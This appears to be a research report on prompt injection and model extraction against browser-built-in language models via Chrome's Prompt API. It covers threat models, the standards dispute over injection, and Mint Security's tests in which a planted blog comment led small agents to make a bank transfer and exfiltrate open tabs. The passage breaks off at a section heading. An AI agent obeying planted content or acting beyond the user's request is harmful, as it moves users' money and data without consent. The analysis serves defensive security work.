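# Prompt injection and model extraction against on-device language models reached through web content: the threat models

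## How web pages reach an on-device model, and what each attacker controls

An on-device language model runs on the user's own computer or phone, which also stores its weights, the numbers that training produces. Web browsers have begun to include such models. Google announced in 2024 that its small model Gemini Nano would come to Chrome (9to5Google, 2026). Since Chrome 148, which Google rolled out around the start of May 2026, websites can send prompts to the model from JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, through an interface called the Prompt API. Microsoft has built the same interface into test versions of its Edge browser, with a different model.

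Prompt injection and model extraction are the main attacks on on-device models reached through web content. Prompt injection means getting a model to treat text as instructions when the developer meant it as material to work on. Model extraction means obtaining a model's weights, or a working imitation of its behaviour, without the owner's permission. How far either attack goes depends on the attacker's position, which security researchers describe with a threat model, an account of what the attacker controls, can observe and wants. For example, someone who posts a comment that a model will later process is in a very different position from someone whose script calls the model directly.

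### Built-in, cloud and site-supplied models

A built-in model is an on-device model that the browser or operating system supplies and many sites share. In Chrome this is Gemini Nano. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser chooses a variant to suit the machine, for example one with 4 billion parameters or one with 2 billion. Edge has used Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 4 billion parameters. In June 2026, Microsoft added a preview of Aion-1.0-Instruct, a smaller model that also runs on computers without a graphics processor (Microsoft, 2026).

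Web developers cannot choose which of these models their pages use. *Intent to Ship* (Bogadi, 2026) announced the API's release on the mailing list where Chrome's engineers decide such matters, and in the discussion that followed, Reilly Grant of the Chrome team wrote, "The browser picks the model." Pages cannot read the model's version from JavaScript, and Chrome switches to new versions while it is running. In Google's *Built-in AI Early Preview Program*, testers are already trying a newer model, Gemma 4, through the same interface. Alex Russell of the Edge team argued in the *Intent to Ship* thread that applications could break when the model changed, and wrote in May 2026 that Edge would keep the API switched off "for now".

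A cloud model, by contrast, runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can charge for, log, slow down or refuse any request. Microsoft says that running a model locally avoids cloud fees, works offline and keeps input on the device. But it also makes the model harder to protect, because there is no server between the caller and the model, and only the browser can count queries or detect suspicious patterns. A developer who uses a cloud model can also keep its instructions hidden on a server, whereas the instructions for a built-in model are normally sent to every visitor in the page's code.

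In a third arrangement, the site supplies the model. The page downloads the weights and runs them through WebGPU, an interface that gives web pages access to the graphics processor. The site then controls the model and its version, but visitors need a large download for each such site, whereas they download a built-in model once for all sites. Weights supplied by a site are also easier to extract, because they pass through the page's own code and any script on the page can access them. Gemini Nano's weights stay behind the Prompt API, which takes text, images or audio from the page and returns text.

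### One call, step by step

A page that wants to use the model begins by calling `LanguageModel.availability()`, stating which kinds of input and which languages it expects to handle. The browser replies with one of four values. "Unavailable" means that the device or the requested options do not qualify. "Downloadable" means that the device could run the model but still lacks something it needs, "downloading" that the transfer is under way, and "available" that a session can start at once. (These values also reveal something about the device, which makes them of interest for fingerprinting, the recognition of a device from its observable characteristics.)

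Many computers cannot run a browser's built-in model. Google (2024) requires Windows 10 or 11, macOS 13 or later, Linux, or a Chromebook Plus; at least 22 GB of free disk space; and an unmetered connection. The machine also needs either more than 4 GB of graphics memory or, to run the model on its main processor, 16 GB of RAM and four cores. Google does not support phones. Edge's preview of Phi-4-mini requires 20 GB of disk space and 5.5 GB of graphics memory. An attack that depends on the built-in model therefore reaches only visitors with fairly capable desktops and laptops.

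Next the page calls `create()`. If the model is not yet on the computer, this call starts the download, but only if the browser has a record that the user has clicked or typed on the page (user activation). Chrome then runs a small test program on the graphics processor to estimate its speed and selects which variant of the model to download. The download continues in the background if the user closes the tab, and resumes after the browser restarts. Until the model is ready, the page can show a progress bar or send its requests to a cloud model. Google's *Inform users of model download* (2025) recommends using a cloud model in the meantime for sites whose data may leave the device.

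`create()` returns a session, an object that holds one conversation. The page can fill it in advance with messages, each with a role. A system message holds the developer's standing instructions, a user message holds a request, and an assistant message holds an answer, either a real earlier one or a sample for the model to imitate. Domenic Denicola, who worked on the design of the API at Chrome, describes these roles as the format on which model providers had mostly converged. The system message must come first. When a session exceeds its context window, the amount of text it can take into account, Chrome drops the oldest exchanges but keeps the system message.

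The page then passes its request to `prompt()`. It may attach a response constraint, which is either a JSON schema (a formal description of a data structure) or a regular expression (a text pattern) that the output must match. In an example from Google's *The Prompt API* (2025), the page asks whether a post is about pottery, and the schema allows only true or false. The code puts the post in the same string as the question, directly below it. Microsoft's documentation uses a restaurant review, for which the model must return "positive", "negative" or "neutral" and a confidence between 0 and 1.

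A page can call `prompt()` to get the whole answer at once or `promptStreaming()` to get it in pieces. Streaming lets users start reading early, and it also lets a script record when each piece arrives. The page can then keep prompting in the same session, clone the session to try several continuations from the same point, or destroy it to free memory. Ordinary web pages in Chrome cannot adjust the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses each word.

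### What falls away once the model is on disk

The sources disagree on whether a page needs a click each time it opens a session. According to MDN's *Using the Prompt API*, `create()` and the other methods always require transient activation, meaning the user has interacted with the page within the last few seconds. Google's documentation limits the requirement to cases where the model is missing or still downloading.

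The evidence is better for Google's Prompt API, which requires the user to interact with a page before it can download the model, but not before it can use a model already downloaded. *Language Model Create User Activation*, a test in the Web Platform Tests collection that browser makers share, requires `create()` to fail when the model is downloadable and the user has not interacted with the page. Once the model is available, the same call must succeed without any recent interaction. The test page had received an earlier click, however, so the test alone does not show that the call would succeed on a page with no clicks at all. The draft standard *Writing Assistance APIs*, whose procedure for creating sessions the Prompt API borrows, checks for activation only if the model has yet to be downloaded. If the model is available, the browser goes straight to loading it.

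Because all sites share the model, the click may have happened on another site on an earlier day. Once a site with a summary button has put the model on the computer, it is available to every site the user visits afterwards. Google notes that calling `availability()` sometimes triggers a download even without a call to `create()`, shortly after a new user profile starts up, if Chrome's scam detection feature is active.

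Chrome requires an unmetered connection only for downloads, and it skips the initial disk space check when it updates a model already in place. It still deletes the model if free space falls too low, possibly in the middle of a session. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* states that any HTTPS site can run an installed model with no consent prompt, usage indicator or rate limit. The draft standard does tell browsers to prevent one page from monopolizing the model, and it mentions queues and rate limits as possible methods, but it leaves the choice to each browser.

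The page must still use HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol, and its document must be active. In Chrome, code in a web worker, a background thread without a page of its own, cannot use the API. Users can turn off on-device AI in Chrome's settings, and companies can block the API on machines they manage. Access also requires a permission that depends on where in the page the code runs.

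### Origins, frames and included scripts

Most of web security depends on browsers keeping websites apart by origin, the combination of scheme, host and port in a page's address. `https://shop.example` and `https://bank.example` are different origins because their hosts differ, so a script on the shop's page cannot read the bank's pages, even when both are open in the same browser.

A page can embed another page in an iframe, and the embedded page keeps its own origin. If the shop displays an advertisement from `https://ads.example` in an iframe, the advertisement's scripts cannot read the shop's page.

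Included scripts run with the full access of the page that loads them, and much of what can go wrong with on-device models follows from this. When the shop's page loads a script file from `https://ads.example` through an ordinary script tag, the browser runs that code as part of the shop's page, with the shop's origin. The code can read what the page displays and what the visitor types into it, and it can call any interface that the shop itself could call. Browsers allow this by design so that sites can use outside libraries for payments, maps or visitor statistics, but the shop has to trust every script it includes. Injected script, which is code from another party that ends up running inside the page through a security flaw, a third-party tag or an extension, has the same access.

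Permissions Policy lets a page decide which powerful features the documents inside it may use. In the draft specification from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, access to the Prompt API depends on a feature named "language-model". Its default allowlist is 'self', so the top-level page and same-origin iframes have access. A cross-origin iframe has access only if the surrounding page adds `allow="language-model"` to the frame. MDN's *Prompt API* explains that when the policy denies access, `availability()` returns "unavailable" and the other methods fail.

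By default, an advertisement in an iframe cannot reach the model, but a script from the same advertising company can if the page includes it directly. This is because the default sets access per document, and an included script runs in the page's own document. A site that doesn't use the model can send an HTTP header that denies its pages access, which also blocks included scripts, but only if someone at the site thinks to set it.

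### Two attackers

Write the prompt as p = (s, u, x). Here s is the developer's instructions, u is the user's request, and x is outside content such as reviews, comments or the text of a web page. The output is y. The model picks its words with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield different outputs, and y is best thought of as a draw from a distribution:

y ~ M(s, u, x; c)

where M is the model and c is the response constraint, if there is one.

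The model receives s, u and x as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments), although the notation separates them. Markers in that sequence distinguish system messages from user messages, but the API has no role for outside content. Usually x goes in a user message next to u, as the post does in Google's pottery example, so a sentence in x can look exactly like a request from the user.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this by planting instructions in content that a model will later process for someone else. Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They argued that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions, and they demonstrated attacks on working systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the model. In the direct form,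 users type the hostile instructions into the prompt themselves.

The content attacker controls x, or more often just a part of it, and has to settle on the text before anyone makes the call. This attacker does not know s or u and usually never sees y. If T is the set of outputs that would serve the attacker's purpose, the task is to choose x so as to maximise

Pr[ M(s, u, x; c) ∈ T ]

over whatever instructions and requests the attacker considers likely. There is one attempt, without feedback, and the text has to work across many different values of s and u.

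With built-in models, the attacker may know more than this suggests. On a public website, s is in the page's code, where the attacker can read it. The attacker can also install the same browser, get the same model and test attacks on it privately for as long as needed. The assumption that s is unknown fits better when the content ends up in a tool behind a company login. In nearly every case, the attacker cannot see u or the outputs that other people receive.

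In round i, the calling attacker chooses the whole prompt pᵢ and the constraint cᵢ, then observes the answer yᵢ and its timing tᵢ. Each choice can depend on all the earlier answers. The attacker also chooses the number of rounds n, limited by the device's speed and how long the visitor stays on the page. The attacker ends up with a record of n entries (pᵢ, cᵢ, yᵢ, tᵢ).

The calling attacker starts with only the user data available to the page, which includes the text on it, whatever the visitor types into it and any stored data its scripts can read. The model adds no private data to this. In its request for a design review by the World Wide Web Consortium's architecture group, W3C TAG's *Prompt API* (2025), the Chrome team stated that the model is never trained on local user-specific data and has no access to any. *Writing Assistance APIs* also forbids browsers from training models on user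 input or storing that input where a model could consult it later. If browsers comply, an attacker on one site cannot question the model to learn what the visitor asked it on another. The page itself may hold almost no user data on a news site, but on a webmail page it holds the visitor's correspondence.

A response constraint limits a content attacker but helps a calling attacker. If the constraint permits only true or false, a content attacker can at most flip the answer, and cannot insert a link or a false warning. A calling attacker benefits because every query returns one bit that a program can use without interpreting a sentence.

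### A review summary from two positions

A shop might use the built-in model to summarise the reviews of a pair of boots. The instructions s are to write two sentences that reflect the range of opinion fairly. The request u is whatever the shopper types, such as "Do these boots keep water out?" The outside content x is the forty most recent reviews, joined into one text.

One of the forty reviewers works for a rival bootmaker. Their review contains an ordinary complaint followed by sentences addressed to a language model. The model will run days later on strangers' computers, with questions the reviewer did not foresee, and perhaps only after newer reviews have pushed this one out of the forty. If the attack works, shoppers read that the boots leak, although no genuine customer reported it. The reviewer can open the page and read a summary, but that is a single sample of y, for the reviewer's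 own question. Even if the shop had used a schema like the one in Microsoft's restaurant example, the planted text could still change "positive" to "negative", because a schema constrains the form of an answer but not whether it is true.

The shop's owner wrote s, can read u as the shopper types it, and can replace x with anything. A hostile owner therefore doesn't need the reviews. A script on the page could give the model the shopper's question and ask whether the writer seems to be buying for a child, restricting the answer to true or false. It could then ask ten more such questions and time the answers to estimate how fast the computer is. If another site has already caused the model to be downloaded, the script can run it without a click from the shopper, who sees no sign that it is running.

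Before the built-in model, the owner could already read what visitors typed and send it to a server for analysis. The model makes this analysis free and runs it on the visitor's hardware, so the owner can collect the conclusions without sending the raw text off the page. The owner can now also study the model itself. Because included scripts have the page's rights, a statistics script on the shop's page could do all of this without the owner's knowledge.

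### Positions and aims

Output distortion means making the model give its user or developer an answer that serves the attacker. Profiling means inferring facts about a visitor or a device. For extraction the target may be the model or someone's prompt. Set against the two attackers, these aims give four cases:

| | Distortion | Profiling or extraction |
|---|---|---|
| **Content attacker** | A planted review tilts the summary that other shoppers read. | Planted text induces the model to put the developer's instructions or the user's request into its output; the attacker gains only if that output travels somewhere the attacker can read it. |
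| **Calling attacker** | A script swaps the shop's prompt for its own, so that visitors read a slanted summary that appears to come from the shop. | A script questions the model about text on the page, times its answers to characterise the device, or collects answers to train an imitation. |

Distortion suits a content attacker, because it can do harm even if the attacker never sees the result. A script already running in the page has less need to distort the model's output, because it could write a false summary into the page directly. Profiling and extraction are easier for the caller, because they depend on seeing the model's answers, preferably many of them.

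A browser extension with broad permissions is in a stronger position than any attacker in the grid. Extensions have had access to the Prompt API since Chrome 138, released in June 2025, and Chrome lets them set sampling parameters that web pages can't. An extension that the user has allowed to read every site can also read across origins, so its H includes the shop, the webmail and the bank.

A program already running on the machine with the user's rights is a stronger attacker still, at least for extraction. It doesn't need the Prompt API, and neither origins nor Permissions Policy apply to it. 9to5Google reported that Gemini Nano's weights are in Chrome's "OptGuideOnDeviceModel" folder, in a file of about 4 GB named `weights.bin`. Such a program can try to copy this file without querying the model. If the file is deleted, Chrome may download it again. According to Digital Trends' *Google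 quietly rewrote Chrome’s AI documentation*, the only supported way to remove the model and prevent its return is the "On-device AI" switch in Chrome's settings.

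## The 2025–2026 dispute over prompt injection in the Prompt API's design

While the Prompt API was still a proposal, browser engineers argued about whether they were responsible for defending against the content attacker. In April 2025, Denicola (2025) announced in *Intent to Prototype* that Chrome would build a trial version, and warned that developers might write code that worked with only one model. The announcement did not list prompt injection among the risks. In May, Denicola asked the Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposed web features for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), to look at the design. The TAG's advice is influential, but the group cannot stop a browser maker from shipping a feature.

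### The August review and its withdrawal

The TAG's minutes for August 4, 2025 show that a member named Ehsan came close to describing the attack. Ehsan asked whether a malicious page could display an item containing a malicious prompt, and mentioned research papers with hidden text that tells language models to review them favourably. This is indirect prompt injection, because the author plants text that a reviewer's tool later gives to a model. Marcos Cáceres, who was drafting the group's response, thought it sounded like a more general problem of society and doubted that it had much to do with the Prompt API.

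Cáceres (2025) listed sixteen concerns in a review posted on August 26. One, labeled "Threat model missing", was that the proposal did not clearly address prompt injection, leakage of history or contamination between origins. This concern included no example of an attack. One of the review's five closing recommendations was to establish a clear threat model.

Denicola (2025) answered 37 minutes later. The review quoted two passages that did not appear in the API's explainer, the document that introduces the proposal. It also criticized the API for not supporting schemas, although the explainer has a section on them. Denicola suspected that a language model had written the review. According to the TAG's minutes for August 11, the draft looked as if ChatGPT had written it, but the group's later apology did not say whether it had. On August 27 the TAG accepted full responsibility, withdrew the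 review and promised a new one.

Denicola originally replied that prompt injection was "not a concern" because the developer, not the user, prompts the model. In an edited version of the reply, Denicola claimed more narrowly that developers supply the prompts directly and that the API gives users and uncontrolled web content no way to inject prompts into a session the developer otherwise controls.

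### Denicola's argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Text enters a session only through the API's own methods, such as `create()` and `prompt()`.
2. Only code running in the page can call those methods on the page's session.
3. The developer is responsible for that code, so the developer supplies every prompt.
4. Prompt injection requires someone other than the developer to supply a prompt.

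If all four hold, prompt injection cannot happen through the Prompt API.

Premises 1 and 2 are sound. A session is an object in the page's own memory, and a script on another site cannot access it. The model also does not read the page by itself. If a shop never passes its reviews to the model, instructions planted in a review have no effect. A browser assistant, by contrast, reads whatever page the user has open, so the product itself gives the model text written by strangers.

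Premise 3 is slightly too strong, because pages also run scripts from advertisers and other outside companies. But a hostile script does not need to inject anything into the developer's session, because it can open its own.

The argument goes wrong between premises 3 and 4, where "supply" changes its meaning. In premise 3, developers supply a prompt by making the call, but in premise 4 they have to write its words as well. The developer in Google's pottery example makes the call, but a stranger wrote the post included in the prompt. In the notation of the previous section, the developer decides how to combine s, u and x, but not what x contains. So Denicola was right that no outsider can write into a session, but it doesn't follow that every instruction in the session comes from the developer.

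Pasting in outside text is also one of the API's main intended uses. The first three uses Google suggests in its documentation are answering questions about a web page, sorting news articles into categories, and hiding articles on topics the user wants to avoid. All three put someone else's writing into the prompt, and Mint Security points out that the model cannot reliably distinguish the developer's words from an adversary's.

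Denicola's position still has some merit as a division of labour, because the API's designers could fairly say that they had no fix to offer. Databases had a similar problem when developers built commands by pasting in visitors' text, and attackers wrote text that the database executed. The remedy was an interface that passes commands and data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Nobody has an equally dependable remedy for language models. The Prompt API could add a role for outside content, but the model would still receive everything as one sequence of tokens, and the role would be only a hint about how to treat some of them.

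But the TAG had asked for a threat model, not a fix. That threat model could have stated that the API keeps outsiders out of the session but does nothing about hostile text the developer puts there, and that developers should plan for such text.

### Chromium's rule for its own features

Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome and Edge are based, already has such guidance for engineers who build models into the browser itself. Its *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* tell them to assume that an attacker who controls any input to a model controls all of its output.

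This is a worst-case assumption and does not mean that every attack works. Let Y(c) be the set of outputs that the response constraint c permits, and let T again be the set that would serve the content attacker. Under the rule, engineers treat the probability of an output in T as 1 whenever T and Y(c) overlap. A feature is then acceptable only if its designers could tolerate every output in Y(c).

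The guidelines conclude that models cannot be used to sanitise data, or make untrusted material safe. For example, a site might let visitors format their comments in HTML, ask the model to remove any scripts, and insert the result into the page. A commenter can try to make the model return a script. If the attempt succeeds, the script runs with the page's rights, and the content attacker becomes a calling attacker. A conventional sanitiser parses the HTML and keeps only the elements on a fixed list, so instructions written in a comment cannot change which elements it allows.

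The rule also means that a site's safety can't depend on asking the model whether a review contains planted instructions and discarding the review if it answers yes. The model's answer is an output, so the engineer has to assume that the reviewer controls it. The check may still catch careless attempts.

The guidelines also restrict how the browser's own code handles the model's output. Chrome must either parse the output in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, or limit the model to simple and safe types of data, such as a list of numbers. A response constraint gives a web developer some of the same protection, but a hostile article can still flip a true-or-false answer. That may be tolerable in a news filter for football scores, but much less so in one that parents rely on.

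Chromium's guidelines do not strictly contradict Denicola. They mainly aim to prevent attackers from running code in the browser or moving user information between origins, and a misleading summary does neither. They also don't bind websites, but their reasoning applies to any program that gives a model untrusted text. A developer who took Denicola's reply as security advice might trust the model's answer because the site wrote the prompt. Under Chromium's rule, the answer is no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy text in the model's input.

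### The second review

In November 2025, Cáceres (2025) reported that the TAG's members could not agree on a resolution, though they encouraged further experiments. This second comment was much longer than the withdrawn review and engaged more closely with the proposal. The group worried that local models would perform badly on cheap devices, that sites would shift their computing costs onto visitors, and that download progress could help sites identify a user.

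The list no longer included prompt injection or the request for a threat model. Two of the remaining concerns were related to prompt injection, though neither involves text from third parties. The TAG warned that browsers would have to add support for JSON Schema, which might open new ways to attack them, and that a response constraint might conflict with instructions in the prompt and confuse the model. It also suggested giving the system prompt its own field, which would make the interface tidier but leave reviews and comments in the user message.

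The comment doesn't explain the omission. TAG members may have accepted Denicola's reply or preferred to spend their effort on other matters. Either way, the TAG never publicly tested the claim that injection was not a concern.

### The decision to ship

On April 1, 2026, Bogadi announced that Google intended to ship the API in Chrome 148. The form listed the TAG review as "Issues addressed". Rick Byers, one of the engineers who approve such requests for Chromium, asked for an explanation, because the fourteen issues filed in response to the TAG's comments were all still open, with little discussion. Byers also thought many of them described risks inherent in the field, which Chrome should accept and learn from after the launch.

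Mike Wasserman of the Chrome team replied that the team had prioritized problems it could not fix later without breaking websites. It had renamed parts of the interface and left the sampling settings out of the launch. Byers was satisfied that the team had dealt with the three blocking issues, and the request had its three approvals by April 8. Nobody in the thread mentioned prompt injection. Under the team's criterion, that issue could wait because Google can add a warning to the documentation at any time without changing the API.

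Google argued that the API should ship because it lets developers do things the browser has no dedicated feature for, and because one shared model saves users bandwidth and disk space. In the announcement, Google acknowledged that models differ and give unpredictable answers. It expected developers to cope by using response constraints and treating the model as an optional extra. It also described developers as "strongly positive".

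Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the API. CyberInsider reported the reasons Jake Archibald gave on Mozilla's standards-position page, chiefly that developers would tune their prompts to one company's model. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, Archibald described writing a system prompt for a home automation system whose speaker had a British voice. The Gemini model's replies sounded American. When he added that the voice was British, the replies became a caricature of British speech, and he had to add further instructions to tone them down. On another model, those corrections might go too far. Sites tuned this way would work worse in other browsers, even one with a better model.

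The same reasoning applies to defences against injection, although Archibald's argument, as reported, does not cover them. A developer might find wording that makes Gemini Nano ignore instructions in reviews, but could not be sure it would work on Edge's model or on Chrome's next one. The API does not name the model, but a page may still be able to identify it by testing its answers, as the TAG acknowledged in November. Archibald expected developers to do this and write for particular models.

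Archibald also objected that developers must accept Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, which forbids some things that the law allows, including certain misleading content. If a site runs its users' writing through the model, it is unclear whether the user, the site or the model's provider is responsible for a violation. The same question would arise if a planted comment made the model produce forbidden text. According to daily.dev, Mozilla proposed instead to experiment first with a browser extension that offers a similar API and lets developers specify the model. Developers could then at least test their defences on the model their users would run.

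The announcement recorded "No signal" from WebKit, the browser engine that Apple develops for Safari, but Maciej Stachowiak of WebKit soon raised concerns. CyberInsider reported that he warned of "calcification", in which websites come to depend on the quirks of a single model, and asked what Google would do if this happened. Byers answered that Chrome could deliberately break such quirks, as it had done before with other features. He also thought that holding back was risky, because users and businesses might leave the web for closed chatbot apps. Denicola, who had left Google by then, supported the launch but sympathised with Mozilla and agreed that the usage policy was a poor fit for a web API.

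Chrome 148 shipped with the API enabled, and Google (2026) listed it in the May 5 release notes. Alex Russell of the Edge team had proposed on April 30 that Chrome disable it and return to a limited trial. Byers objected that Chrome normally reserves such late reversals for emergencies involving serious harm to users. *Lazy and Prompt* (Ott, 2026) also challenged the evidence of demand, pointing out that a page Google had set up to collect developers' interest received two responses in seven months. Reilly Grant of the Chrome team had already conceded in the approval thread that Google "dropped the ball" on publishing developer feedback.

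### Positions since the launch

On May 22, Byers wrote again on behalf of Chromium's API owners, the group that had approved the launch. They had met twice about the objections and now saw "significant cause for concern" about whether the API could work consistently across browsers. They asked the Chrome team what it could deliver within three to six months. They mainly wanted public tests, based on real uses, comparing how well different models perform. They also wanted Chrome to be willing to change the API if that helped other browsers, to consider an open-source implementation of similar quality, and to share what it learned whenever it changed the model. The owners did not ask for tests of how easily planted text sways each model, though these would fit naturally in a public test set.

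Microsoft has continued its trial, and in June 2026 it invited developers to use its new Aion model to check whether their code worked across models. Its documentation still describes the Prompt API as experimental, and Microsoft expects APIs for specific tasks, such as writing assistance and translation, to succeed it. That change would make browser makers partly responsible for resisting prompt injection, because they decide how to instruct the model when a page requests a summary of an article that may be hostile.

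By August 2026, the documentation site MDN carried a warning that two browser vendors opposed the API. The second is almost certainly Apple, given Stachowiak's comments. The TAG appears not to have issued a further opinion.

As of May 2026, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification for the Prompt API had no threat model of its own. Its security section was two sentences referring readers to *Writing Assistance APIs*, and its introduction was the single word "TODO".

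## A blog comment that steers an agent built on Gemini Nano

In May 2026, soon after the Prompt API reached ordinary websites, the security firm Mint tested what a content attacker could do to software built on the API. Mint's *Beware of the tiny agents in your browser* describes two small Chrome extensions that work as browser agents, programs in which a language model decides what to click, type and send. In each test, the attacker only posted a comment under a news article. One comment led to a bank transfer in another tab, and another made an agent send the contents of the user's open tabs to an outside server.

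### Two extensions and two comments

Both extensions start automatically on every page the user visits. They send the page's text to Gemini Nano along with a list of tools, which are functions the model can call through the extension. `fill` types a value into a form field, `click` presses a button or link, and `fetch` sends an HTTP request, optionally with the text of other tabs attached. The model can use `fill` and `click` on any open tab by giving part of its title or address. Mint kept the tools generic, so none was made specifically for moving money.

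The first extension plans all its actions in one call to the model, made with a response constraint. It receives a JSON list of tool calls and runs them all. The second acts step by step, in a ReAct loop. On each turn the model writes a thought and picks one action, and the extension runs the action and adds the result to the next prompt, until the model ends the loop. This extension can also list and read the open tabs. According to Mint Security, commercial agents such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas have much the same design, with larger models and more tools.

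In the bank scenario, the victim has left a bank's dashboard open and is reading an article in another tab. Three of the four comments under the article are harmless. The fourth, from an account with a verified badge that poses as a bank's security service, contains several hundred words addressed to an AI agent. The single-call extension responded with four tool calls. One sent the bank tab's contents to an outside server, two filled in the recipient's account and the amount, and the last clicked the button that sends the money. The victim, still reading the article, wouldn't learn of the transfer until they returned to the bank tab.

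The other scenario tested how much an attacker could collect without knowing what the victim had open. The tabs included an email thread, a calendar, a list of cloud-computing accounts and the same bank. The attacker's instructions, in a comment under a different article, were to send all the tabs in a single request. The agent needed only one tool call because the extension's own code gathered the data. Mint's opening summary lists only the tabs' addresses and titles, but its detailed account also lists their visible text among the captured data. The extension could read the tabs because it had permission to read every site, which Mint says AI productivity extensions already request at installation.

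Mint reports success rates only for different wordings of the attack. One variant, meant to confuse the model about conversation roles, worked in 0 of 5 attempts against the single-call extension. Others, in everyday language, worked in 5 of 5. These samples are very small. A comment that works half the time will succeed in five straight attempts about 3% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for a perfect score is roughly 48% to 100%. *RIPA* (2026), a study of injection attacks on robots controlled by language models, ran each attack 100 times and found that five runs would have made every model appear either completely vulnerable or completely safe.

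The extensions were also easy targets. Mint wrote them itself, nobody else uses them, and they run without any request from the user. This means u, in the notation used earlier, was empty, so the comment did not have to compete with a user's task. Mint found no flaw in Chrome or Gemini Nano and did not attack anyone else's product. It cites work by Brave, another browser maker, which showed in August 2025 that a hidden Reddit comment could make Comet take a one-time password from the user's Gmail. Mint showed that the whole chain can work on a model small enough to run inside the browser. How often it would work against an extension that people use is still unknown.

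### How a distorted answer becomes a transfer

The attack has two stages. First the comment distorts the model's output, and then the application acts on it. In the earlier notation, with T for the outputs that serve the attacker,

Pr[harm] = Pr[y ∈ T] × Pr[the application carries out y | y ∈ T]

The comment can influence only the first factor. The application's developer largely determines the second, which was close to 1 in Mint's extensions because they passed the model's answer directly to the tools.

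This is why Mint Security treats the list of tools as the real security boundary. Without `fetch`, the second attack could not have sent the tabs out, but the first could still have moved the money with `fill` and `click`. Mint therefore recommends narrow tools. A model can combine generic clicks into a bank transfer, whereas a dedicated transfer function can only make transfers and always asks the user to approve them.

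Running the model locally kept the victim's data from Google, as Google promises in its documentation, but it did not stop the extension from sending the data to the attacker.

### What remains without tools

If a website only displays the model's answer, the attacker has no tools to use, and the harm depends on whether someone believes the answer. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested this kind of attack on models generating compliance documents, which companies use to show that they meet technical or legal requirements. Text planted in the source material falsified the generated document in 84% to 90% of cases on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in 56% on GPT-4o and in 11% on Claude Sonnet 5. The source documents were synthetic, and the study did not check whether the models' answers were correct without an attack.

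Developers of large models seem to have concentrated on protecting tool use. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks in which a model uses tools. Planted instructions hijacked the model in 0.2% of cases. On a benchmark of plain text tasks, where the planted text added an unrelated instruction, the rate was 52.6%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 2.3% and 74.6%.

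Injections already on the web succeed much less often than these laboratory attacks. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion URLs in a public web archive and confirmed 12,075 injections. Only 220 came from user contributions such as comments, and site operators had placed most of the rest. They then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing a sample of 100 of these injections. Small models followed the planted instruction in 4.2% of runs, and larger ones in 0.6% to 1.2%. Most of the injections were stock phrases not tuned to a particular model or task, which probably explains much of the gap between these results and the laboratory ones.

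The page's format also mattered. Small models followed the instruction in 8.0% of runs when they received the page as plain text, because plain text doesn't show that the instruction came from an HTML comment or a hidden element. Keeping the markup is not an easy fix for a built-in model, since raw HTML is long and the small models often failed to produce a usable answer from it. Markup also wouldn't mark an ordinary reader's comment as hidden, because the comment is visible on the page.

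As with the shop's reviews, a response constraint controls the form of an answer, not whether it is true. The constraint in Mint's single-call extension didn't help, because a transfer to a thief has the same form as a transfer to a landlord. It may even have helped the attacker by preventing a small model from producing invalid JSON. A developer can do better by narrowing the choices, for example by letting the model select only from the user's saved payees. That excludes the thief's account, although the model could still pick the wrong payee.

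### Whether small models are easier to steer

Planted text can steer a model only if the model treats it as an instruction and is able to carry it out. A small model may be worse at telling instructions from the text it is given to read, but it is also worse at carrying out complicated tasks. Chen and colleagues measured both effects on a model with 4 billion parameters (about the size of Gemini Nano's larger variant in Chrome) and on one with 27 billion.

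| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple planted instruction in a text task succeeds | 100% | 100% |
| Planted instruction hijacks a tool task (AgentDojo) | 3.4% | 26.7% |
| Model completes the tool task when there is no attack | 43.3% | 89.7% |

Both models followed every simple instruction. In the tool tasks, the small model was harder to hijack, most likely because it was bad at those tasks. It finished fewer than half of them even when nobody interfered. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a similar trade-off, in which the models that were best at their proper task were also the easiest to manipulate.

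The trend is weak within a single family of models. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran the same 480 prompts on five sizes of Qwen-2.5. Attacks succeeded 32% of the time at 0.5 billion parameters, 37% to 38% at 1.5 and 3 billion, 47% at 7 billion and 43% at 14 billion. On Llama-3.1-8B, from another developer, they succeeded only 27% of the time. Results are even less consistent for models that rank search results. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), one kind of planted text succeeded 75% of the time on a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 3% of the time on the next size up. Larger Gemma-3 models, however, were generally more vulnerable than smaller ones.

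*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tried 94 hostile prompts on ten small models. The four with fewer than 2 billion parameters failed on 31% to 71% of the prompts, and the six with 3 to 7 billion never failed. The larger models' results are poor evidence that a 4-billion-parameter model can safely summarise a comment section, because the testers gave the prompts to the models directly, as a user would, instead of hiding them in material for another task. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters was among those that never failed, but planted text in the compliance study succeeded against a Mistral model of the same size 84% of the time.

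Short, simple instructions look like the main danger for a built-in model. One of Mint Security's attacks needed a single tool call, and the other needed four calls in a single answer. Mint saw Nano reason poorly over several steps and lose track of the conversation after a few turns, but these weaknesses did not prevent the attacks.

### Training models to separate instructions from data

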